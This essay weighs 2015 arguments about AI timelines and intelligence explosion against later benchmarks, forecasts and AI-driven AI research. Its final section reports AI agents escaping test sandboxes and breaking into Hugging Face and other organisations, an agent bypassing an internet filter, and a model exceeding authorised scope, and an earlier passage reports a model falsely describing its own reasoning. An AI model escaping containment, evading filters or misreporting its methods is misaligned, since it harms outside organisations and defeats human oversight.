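In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI praised Brooks's post for dispelling myths about current systems but objected to how people used such facts. Brooks accurately described what a Roomba knows, but Bostrom had made no claims about Roombas. MIRI observed that Bostrom and Hawking easily look like naive technophobes to somebody whose day job is testing edge-detection software.

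Pinker also noted that the predicted date for human-level AI keeps receding. Mocking forecasters, he wrote that it was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been", and in the same essay he described progress as "hype-defyingly slow". Rhodes (2015), in *What do psychologists think about machines that think?*, published in The Psychologist, mistook the joke for Pinker's own forecast. Many people now find the resulting range, 2030–2040, plausible, but Pinker did not predict it.

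His own view was that a machine could in principle match and exceed the human mind but probably never would, because nobody would have a lasting commercial reason to build it. Inventing the car didn't require duplicating the horse, and a program that predicts epidemics doesn't need to attract a mate. Nobody is trying to sell a program that seeks a mate, but his prediction about commercial incentives has not held up. Companies found that one large model trained on a wide range of material could translate, write code and tutor children, often better than programs made for only one of those jobs. They now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the data centres that run such models, and several name human-level AI or something beyond it as their goal.

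### Moore's law and old algorithms

The physicist Lee Smolin wrote on Edge that people worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some people did argue like this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Ray Kurzweil's belief in an exponential "law of accelerating returns". From it he predicts that AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold.

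Muehlhauser answered that neither MIRI, nor Bostrom's institute, nor *Superintelligence* made that argument. He wrote for MIRI that some areas of AI had advanced exponentially and others hadn't, and that most had no good measure of progress to plot. He called his group's reasoning "fox-ish", after the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "foxes", forecasters who combine many small considerations instead of relying on one big idea. This reasoning led to a very wide range of possible dates for human-level AI.

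He then cited the poll by Müller and Bostrom, in which the median answers of the most-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070, assuming nothing badly disrupted science. Muehlhauser said he and Bostrom would put more weight on later years than these researchers did. They wanted safety work to start early because they expected it to take decades. So Smolin had the camps roughly reversed, at least as far as MIRI was concerned.

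Muehlhauser slightly misread the poll, though. He took it to mean that the researchers "largely expect" human-level AI in the second half of the century, but the median year for even odds was 2050, so the typical respondent thought it just as likely to arrive in the first half. By most definitions, human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2024, but this doesn't count against the researchers, who gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then.

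Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, made a technical version of the Moore's law objection. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, Kosko (2015) wrote that machines don't think. They approximate functions, turning inputs into outputs as a calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3. He traced k-means clustering, the most popular method for grouping unlabelled data, to the 1960s. Backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing the output error back through the layers and adjusting each connection to reduce it, got its name in the 1980s but is older. He noted that both are special cases of one standard statistical procedure, which climbs a hill of probability and usually stops at the nearest peak, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. He bet that tomorrow's machines would also run old algorithms on faster computers.

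Others agreed about the history. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter* (2015), Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who had worked on neural networks in the 1980s, dated the learning algorithms to that decade, when computers could simulate only a few hundred model neurons. Marti Hearst, who works on language and search at Berkeley, attributed the gains in speech recognition to data, storage and fast networks. Brooks, though a critic of the hype, disagreed with Kosko and wrote that the new networks "critically" relied on new scientific innovations as well as on data and server farms.

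Brooks was closer to the truth. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw directly on every other word, and nearly all of today's chatbots use it. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is an eightfold saving over two years, while Moore's law gives a doubling. Kosko could rightly reply that many of these savings come from the "clever tricks and tweaks" that he had allowed for, and that backpropagation still does the training. His bet was half good, but it settles less than he expected, because knowing that a system learns by hill climbing, using only addition and multiplication, doesn't tell us how capable it can become.

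Seth Lloyd, an MIT physicist who works on quantum computing, made a similar slip. In *Shallow Learning* he calls deep learning "informationally broad" but "conceptually shallow", because it analyses vast amounts of data to tell us what our own brains already knew, such as whether a scrawled digit is a 5 or a 7. He recalls that researchers in the 1980s had said their networks would manage this if only they had much bigger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. "Now it is so," he writes. Lloyd took this to show how little was going on in the networks. But the researchers had correctly predicted that scale alone would turn a failure into a success, which is a fair reason to wonder what more scale would do.

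### When does the curve bend?

Neil Gershenfeld accepted that AI was growing exponentially but expected the growth to level off. In *Yes, But*, Gershenfeld (2015) wrote that disruptive technologies start out growing exponentially, but the early doublings go unnoticed because the numbers are small. Then the growth seems to explode, and people make exaggerated claims and warnings. "That's around when growth limits usually kick in", he wrote, and the curve becomes a sigmoid, an S-shape that levels off. He thought AI was following this pattern in 2015.

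A small calculation shows the difficulty. If an ability starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling *K*, the standard S-curve gives its level after *t* years as *K* × 2^*t* / (*K* − 1 + 2^*t*).

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |

The two curves are indistinguishable after five years, but after ten, one has completed half its growth and the other has hardly begun. Gershenfeld was surely right that nothing doubles for ever, but that doesn't show where the ceiling is, and his essay contains no estimate of it. Lanier's objection to forecasting from acceleration alone also applies to forecasts of a slowdown.

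Claims that progress was slowing continued after the Edge debates. In December 2017 François Chollet, who wrote a widely used programming library for neural networks, said that diminishing returns had already set in for most of the problems that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech. The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted him at the head of *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, where Marcus asked whether the method was nearing its limits. Within a year or so the first large language models appeared. In a sense returns were diminishing even then. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a tenfold increase in computing cut such models' error in predicting text by only about 11 per cent. But small cuts in that error kept coming with large gains in what the models could do. In a later talk (*Transcript of Professor Neil Gershenfeld’s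 Talk at AI World Society Summit*), Gershenfeld credited AI's results to steady scaling and not to a breakthrough, and added that AI still lacked a body.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Newton

Russell answered Brooks's timescale of centuries with an example from September 1933. On the 11th, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the hope of getting power from transmuting atoms as "the merest moonshine". On the 12th, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a road in London. Russell concluded that an idea that makes something possible may come only hours after an authority calls it impossible.

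The story is accurate, but it makes his case look stronger than it is. Szilard had an idea that day but no material in which it would work. In late 1938 other scientists discovered that uranium splits, the following March Szilard confirmed that the splitting releases neutrons, and in December 1942 the first reactor ran. The machine came nine years after the dismissal, which is still far short of centuries. Rutherford was also right that the method he had in mind, firing charged particles at atoms, uses more energy than it yields. His mistake was to assume that this was true of every method. Brooks's remarks about the deep learning of 2014 could lead readers to the same mistake.

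One such case can't show how often experts are wrong to call something impossible. Russell picked it because it was startling, and people rarely tell stories about the experts who turned out to be right. Pinker wrote that failed expert predictions cut "both ways", and he listed advances that experts had predicted but that haven't happened, including underwater cities, colonies on Mars and nuclear-powered cars. Working out how often a confident "not for centuries" fails within a few decades would require a full list of such statements, which neither man had. But Russell needed only a more than infinitesimal chance. One counterexample is enough to show that an eminent roboticist's confidence can't rule that out, though it doesn't show whether the chance is 2 per cent or 60.

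Brooks has since drawn his own analogy from nuclear physics. In an interview quoted in *best thing i read this week* (2025), he says that human-level AI could be 300 years away "because we're dealing in the wrong kind of stuff". He compares this to Newton's years of work on alchemy, which were bound to fail because turning one element into another takes a nuclear reaction, and nobody knew about the nucleus.

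Both analogies come from the history of attempts to change one element into another. Before anyone knew of the nucleus, no amount of work at the furnace would have succeeded. Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911, and within a decade he had changed one element into another himself. Brooks and Russell therefore disagree about whether AI in 2014 was in Newton's position or Rutherford's. Analogies can't settle that, but seeing whether the existing methods kept gaining abilities or got stuck can help.

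### The claim that progress was slow

Several measurements show that they did not get stuck. METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about eight doublings from GPT-4 in three years.

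METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the latest figure is a lower bound. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is only a third of one doubling. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person two days. Even on METR's tasks of that length, the model fails half the time.

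AI has improved even faster at mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute, had mathematicians write new problems for a test called FrontierMath, and the hardest group, Tier 4, could take a specialist weeks. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reissued the set, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. These problems make the exact scores less reliable, but they can't explain most of the rise.

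ARC-AGI-3 is a useful check because its designer, Chollet, was a sceptic. He created the first ARC test in 2019 to measure what he thought deep learning lacked, the ability to work out a new kind of puzzle from very little experience. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model scored about half of one per cent at the launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day it reached 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and manages its memory. That harness used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was human-level AI.

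So Pinker's claim that progress was slow has failed, and so has his assurance that there would be "plenty of time for feedback from incremental implementations". The bend Gershenfeld expected did not come around 2015. Kosko's expectation that machines would merely recognise richer patterns was true only if solving research mathematics counts as recognising a pattern, which would make the term too broad to exclude anything. Some of Brooks's claims have failed too. Language models do represent cats as closer to dogs than to salamanders. Brooks also wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a broad knowledge of the world to a robot, but by 2023 Google had done so with RT-2, a robot that picked up a rock when asked for an improvised hammer.

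### Performance and competence

In his essay for the annual question, Brooks made a different argument, which has lasted much better. He argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it. Chess programs had outplayed every human for years, yet they couldn't explain why a move was good and didn't know they were playing a game. A network could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could locate the baby only vaguely, and a grotesque collage of baby parts might have fooled it. It would have been useless for showing a robot where to hold a baby's bottle. Brooks compared people who inferred from such results that runaway AI was imminent to people who see a better petrol engine and expect a warp drive.

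He said it was an open question how long it would take to give networks a sense of spatial structure, and he recalled that many researchers had wrongly been sure that backpropagation had no future. The gaps he listed have mostly closed. Programs now trace the outline of each object in a photograph, and chess programs can teach people, with some help. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. Four grandmasters got better at puzzles built on those ideas after studying AlphaZero's moves.

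But closing particular gaps doesn't refute Brooks's warning about inference, and new gaps keep appearing where he would expect them. In 2025 METR gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but when people read the code that had passed, they found none of it good enough to use as it was. It lacked proper tests of its own or broke the project's conventions. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now old, but time horizons rest on automatic scoring, so they may overstate how much usable work a model can do.

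Explanation is another gap. Brooks said in 2014 that deep learning doesn't help a machine explain how it "knows" something. Chatbots now explain themselves fluently, but their explanations can be false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside one of their models when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. The answer was right, but the model hadn't used that method. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that Brooks considers large language models "masterful bullshitters", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of people who speak without caring whether what they say is true.

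Part of the dispute about "understanding" is the empirical question of how well a system that succeeds at one task will do on a neighbouring one that nobody prepared it for. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to measure this, and scores rose from almost zero to most of the maximum within six months, though they differed greatly between harnesses. The rest is Gelernter's question of whether the system experiences anything, and it is hard to see how a test score could settle that.

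Brooks's argument also proves less about danger than he wanted. He thought a harmful AI would need dexterous hands and a deep understanding of people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no hands and didn't need to understand anyone there. Their abilities were uneven but good enough for the break-in, and if anything the unevenness made them harder to predict.

### Brooks keeps score

Unusually for a public sceptic, Brooks puts dates on his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of them about self-driving cars, space travel, robots and AI, and promised to review it every year for 32 years, until he was 95, according to a newspaper column on ArcaMax. He predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. In *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, Hiltzik (2026) quotes him as saying this is "so much harder than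 most people imagine".

One of his 2018 predictions was that people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. He later counted the large language models behind ChatGPT as that next big thing, and the transformer paper had come out about six months before his list. The prediction was impressive, but counting it as correct is generous because language models are themselves deep learning.

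The eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), covers what Brooks had nearly got wrong and what he had missed eight years earlier. It adds new predictions on quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and language models. He expects robot hands to remain far behind human ones beyond 2036. Around the middle of the year he retired the old tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He will still review three sets of technologies every January.

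His caution has proved most accurate on hardware. Robotaxis arrived years later than their makers had promised, and household robots remain mostly demonstrations. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus expected household robots to stay "all demo and very little product", citing Brooks. He also predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen confident predictions for 2025 were correct.

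Such scorecards favor forecasters who always say "not yet." Most promised products arrive late, so these forecasters are right most of the time, but their mistakes are mainly about the rare thing that matters most. Brooks has shown that turning a demonstration into a product takes years. That delay depends on factories, customers and safety rules as much as on intelligence, so it is much weaker evidence about an ability that spreads as software. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days of its release.

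### Where the forecasts stand

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predictions on other subjects, about human-level AI. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

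The 2026 panel's date of 2050 is the same one the most-cited researchers gave more than a decade earlier, which is odd after so much progress. Different definitions explain some of this. The earlier poll asked about matching a typical person in most professions, whereas the institute asked about machines that beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so one difficult profession could delay the date. The 2026 figure is also conditional. The panel gave roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), which on its face is more sceptical than the earlier poll.

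The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of progress. As of July 2026, the crowd's estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. These forecasters use a looser definition and choose which questions to answer, so they may lean towards enthusiasm. The two groups' estimates are about 18 years apart, and part of the disagreement is over how the question is worded.

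## Could machines improve beyond human control?

Whenever human-level AI comes, people will have less time to correct its faults if the first such machine can build a better one. Irving Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first such machine. Norvig quoted the passage in his answer to Edge, up to Good's remark that this would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but left out the condition that follows, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The Edge respondents disagreed about both the explosion and whether people could keep control.

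### Is intelligence a single thing?

Norvig thought Good fetishized intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". The smartest person isn't always the most successful, he wrote, and governments don't always adopt the wisest policies. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the news from the Middle East without finding a solution. He was fairly sure that a machine that thought like a person but a thousand times faster, one of the forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes, would not have found one either. He also cited computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires. A wide class of problems requires more computing power than anyone will have, however clever the solver is.

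He is probably right about the Middle East. An hour at a thousand times human speed is about half a working year, and diplomats have spent far longer trying to make peace there. But a machine that can't make peace might still be very good at designing AI, which is all Good's argument requires. Human researchers are subject to the same limits from complexity theory, and they have still improved AI enormously.

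Poggio (2015), who studies the brain and machine learning at MIT, argued in *"Turing+" Questions* that intelligence involves many separate problems. He compared the word "intelligence" to the word "life" in the early twentieth century, when popular science journals wrote about "the problem of life" as though one discovery would solve it. Biology turned out to contain many problems, and he expected the same of intelligence. For example, recognising an object and recognising a face seem almost the same task, but they use rather different parts of the visual cortex. He concluded that there was little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman thinking machine, because no single discovery would produce one.

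Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, made the stronger claim that whatever program makes a mind clever at one kind of problem also makes it stupid at other kinds. The universe is vast and brains are tiny, so evolution selected shortcuts, each of which handles one kind of information and throws nearly everything else away. Tooby called these programs idiot savants. A mind bundles many of them together and has the difficult task of working out which one to trust at any moment. Tooby experienced this difficulty halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence and that adding transistors will not make one appear.

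A respectable mathematical version of this argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. They imply that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But that average includes problems with no pattern, which hardly anyone needs to solve. Real problems share a lot of structure, so one method can be good at many of them.

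The iron law has not done well as a prediction about AI. Under a strict version, a model that improved at one thing would get worse at something else. Yet a single network now answers questions about the objects and people in a photograph, translates, and writes code. Epoch AI can summarise a model's results on many tests in one number, its Capabilities Index, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A weaker version of the law survives, since models that solve research mathematics still make mistakes that no mathematician would.

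Even in Tooby's account, there is no obvious limit to how far machines could improve. He wrote that evolution had tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs and that a "limitless wealth" of new savants could still be built. A machine that quickly invented these savants and learned when to use each would be doing roughly what Good described.

### Dietterich's four steps

In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University complains that people talk as if AI researchers were handling "Smartonium", a substance that explodes when enough of it is in one place. He argues that connecting AI programs to each other would not cause an intelligence explosion. Somebody would have to build a very particular kind of system, one that repeatedly goes through four steps.

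1. The system runs experiments on the world. Pure reasoning can extend knowledge in mathematics and parts of physics, but most science needs evidence, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider.

2. The experiments uncover simplifying structures, regularities that make an otherwise hopeless calculation manageable.

3. The system uses those structures to design and build new algorithms and new computing devices.

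4. It gives its creations autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the same steps and produce more powerful "offspring".

The simplifying structures matter because faster computers alone help little. For many problems in AI research, every known method that always finds the exact answer takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra stop on a delivery route doubles the time it takes to find the shortest route, and a computer can handle 50 stops in a day, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 60, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A good shortcut helps far more. In 2006 a group of mathematicians used geometry to rule out nearly all the alternatives and prove that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. An intelligence explosion would need a long run of such discoveries. Dietterich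 thought they might run out, but he added that few engineers or computer scientists would say their field had reached its limits.

Dietterich considered experiments, shortcuts and automated design harmless in themselves and potentially very beneficial. He saw the danger in "reproduction with autonomy". Nearly all the offspring would fail, as nearly all first prototypes do, but with enough attempts he could not rule out an intelligence explosion. He considered regulating research on automated design, since almost no AI systems were then designing algorithms or devices, but decided that such rules would be difficult to enforce. He preferred to limit the resources that an automated designer can give to what it designs. Some people had objected that a devious system could persuade its keepers to give it more. Dietterich thought this made great science fiction, but he said such limits are easy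 to set in practice and engineers impose them every day when they test new devices.

### How much time would there be?

Pinker was confident that people could guard against a much wider range of dangers. In his January essay he found it bizarre to think that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along, using the same common sense that went into "food processors, table saws, space heaters, and automobiles". He thought the alarm made sense only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions, but he expected "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He compared the fears to the Y2K bug, the date error that people had expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000.

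These examples don't support the argument well. American regulators estimate that table saws still cause thousands of amputations a year. Around 2000 the inventor Stephen Gass offered saw makers a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. They turned it down, so he started a company to sell it himself. Common sense does produce safeguards, but often after the injuries and only when somebody will pay. That is tolerable with saws, because each accident hurts one person and everybody else can learn from it. The Y2K bug did little harm partly because programmers had spent years fixing it beforehand, and the people worried about AI were asking for the same kind of early work.

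Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, gave a reason to doubt that the feedback would last. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. If so, engineers would get plenty of practice on weak systems and very little on the systems where a mistake would be hardest to undo. He didn't defend this claim in the essay, and it rests on the argument in his book that a machine can eventually supply most of the design effort for its own improvement. He qualified it by noting that "human-level" may not mean much for some kinds of machine. He also allowed that controlling a superintelligence might turn out to be easy. But recent work suggested that the problem was harder than people had supposed, and he wanted mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and perhaps philosophers to start on it early, so that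 they would already be in place when its nature became clearer.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of two institutes that study existential risk, called for something similar, using the atomic bomb as his example. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) recalled that physicists on the Manhattan Project investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and reported their answer in LA-602. He considered it the first piece of research on existential risk. He placed the report six months before the first test, but it is dated August 1946, a year after the test. The physicists had, however, worked through the question before the test. Tallinn thought AI was harder to analyse because it is a "meta-technology" that can develop further technologies, possibly without people.

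The physicists in his analogy could calculate that a burning patch of air would lose more energy than it released, by a comfortable margin. In 2015, nobody had a comparable equation for whether an intelligence explosion would sustain itself. Economists have since begun to write one, and AI companies have begun to publish some of the numbers needed to use it.

### AI systems that do AI research

When Dietterich wrote, AI systems were used for logistics, medical diagnosis and face recognition, and he said such uses posed no risk of a chain reaction. Building better AI is now one of the main uses of AI at the leading AI companies. The companies call the possible end point "recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds, "We are not there yet", and does not consider the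 outcome inevitable.

The clearest progress has been in experiments. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August the company ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Its research organisation got 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the people's. OpenAI wants an automated researcher, which would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

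Running time tends to overstate effort, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as having done a full workday. OpenAI was fairly open about such problems. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. The company's computing capacity had also grown a lot since 2025, so the agents weren't the only reason for the extra experiments.

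The evidence for simplifying structures is real but patchier. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that these include algorithms used to train the models AlphaEvolve runs on. DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries had cut the training time of Gemini, the company's main model, by 1 per cent. This is a complete loop of the kind Dietterich described, except that people chose the problem and installed the result. The gain was also small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Human researchers found most of those improvements.

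Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of this work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at level 5.

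According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The measurement is Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. Even if every grade is right, Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without producing a quarter of the progress, because the tasks left to people may be the ones that slow everything down.

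Anthropic's engineers can now get code faster than they can check it, so human review has become the bottleneck, The Decoder reports. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 80 per cent of a project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project takes 28 per cent of its old time (20 for the rest plus 8 for the code), so it speeds up by a factor of about 3.6. In Anthropic's tests, according to the same report, the speed-up that its models achieved on a piece of training code rose from threefold to 52-fold. That is a large gain on one well-defined job, but Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress.

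METR was not fully satisfied with how Anthropic reached such conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the company's February 2026 risk report and models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR pointed out that surveys of this sort make it difficult to get well-calibrated answers. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had actually been 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since, but people's ability to judge their own speed probably hasn't. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it.

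That leaves offspring with autonomy and resources. Agents at Anthropic can now hand hours of work to other agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Most of the agents started by other agents are temporary, though, and starting another agent does not create one more intelligent than the original.

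Some researchers have come closer on a small scale. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, covers agents that rewrite their own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. This agent keeps variants of itself, tests them, and builds new variants from the promising ones, which is almost exactly Dietterich's "reproduction with variation". Over many rounds, it raised its score on a test of software repairs from 20 to 50 per cent. But it could change only its tools and its way of working, not its underlying language model, and its makers kept it in a closed environment. Training a new leading model takes an enormous data centre, and people still decide when to use one.

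### Is the feedback strong enough?

Good treated an intelligence explosion as certain once the first ultraintelligent machine existed. Cunningham and eight co-authors, all economists, show that it isn't, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find. They ask whether progress would speed up by itself, hold steady or fizzle out if nobody added any researchers or computers.

The answer depends on an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Here it is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic progress when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Better algorithms affect later progress directly, because earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. The economists multiply the elasticities for each step of this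 route through AI, then add the direct effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, and that algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient make AI 1 per cent more capable, which speeds up research by 0.4 per cent. The total is 0.4 + (1 × 0.4) = 0.8, so progress slows down. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, the total is 0.4 + (1 × 0.8) = 1.2, so progress accelerates. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year and the elasticities never change.

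| Doubling | Total 0.8 | Total 1.0 | Total 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12.0 | 3.4 |

In the last column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than eight years. No real system could do this, because something would run out first. But early on it would be hard to tell which column applied, since the cases differ by only a few months after two doublings.

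Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though this is based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed and may well be too high. So the feedback is not yet strong enough, but there is ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the group called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

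The loop could also weaken as it runs. Researchers might lack the computing power to test all the ideas that AI gives them, the data to train on, or the judgment to choose among the ideas. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues for scepticism in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects AI models to become central to their own development and to change society enormously, but he also expects friction. He argues that as a company adds agents and computing power to a problem, the agents repeat more of each other's work. He thinks that in hindsight the trend will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

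Cunningham and colleagues also raise a possibility that Poggio and Tooby might have liked. AI could rapidly improve at the narrow skills that raise AI research scores without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. The result would be an explosion of sorts, confined to the laboratories. This would vindicate part of the iron law but offer limited reassurance about control, because writing software and finding security flaws are close to the skills that would improve first.

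The economists' condition also weakens Dietterich's proposal to prevent an explosion by limiting resources. A limit on computing power would stop any loop that needs ever more of it, but the condition assumes fixed resources. If the total is above one, progress accelerates on the computers a company already has, so a limit at the present level would not stop it. The people in charge would have to reduce the computing power the systems already use, or stop the research.

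### Limits that failed, and people who noticed

An attack in July 2026 is evidence against Dietterich's other assumption, that engineers can easily keep a new system within its limits. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environments and then broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

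OpenAI then shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, after early signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it confined work on the model to more secure environments. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

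The stricter limits also failed. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

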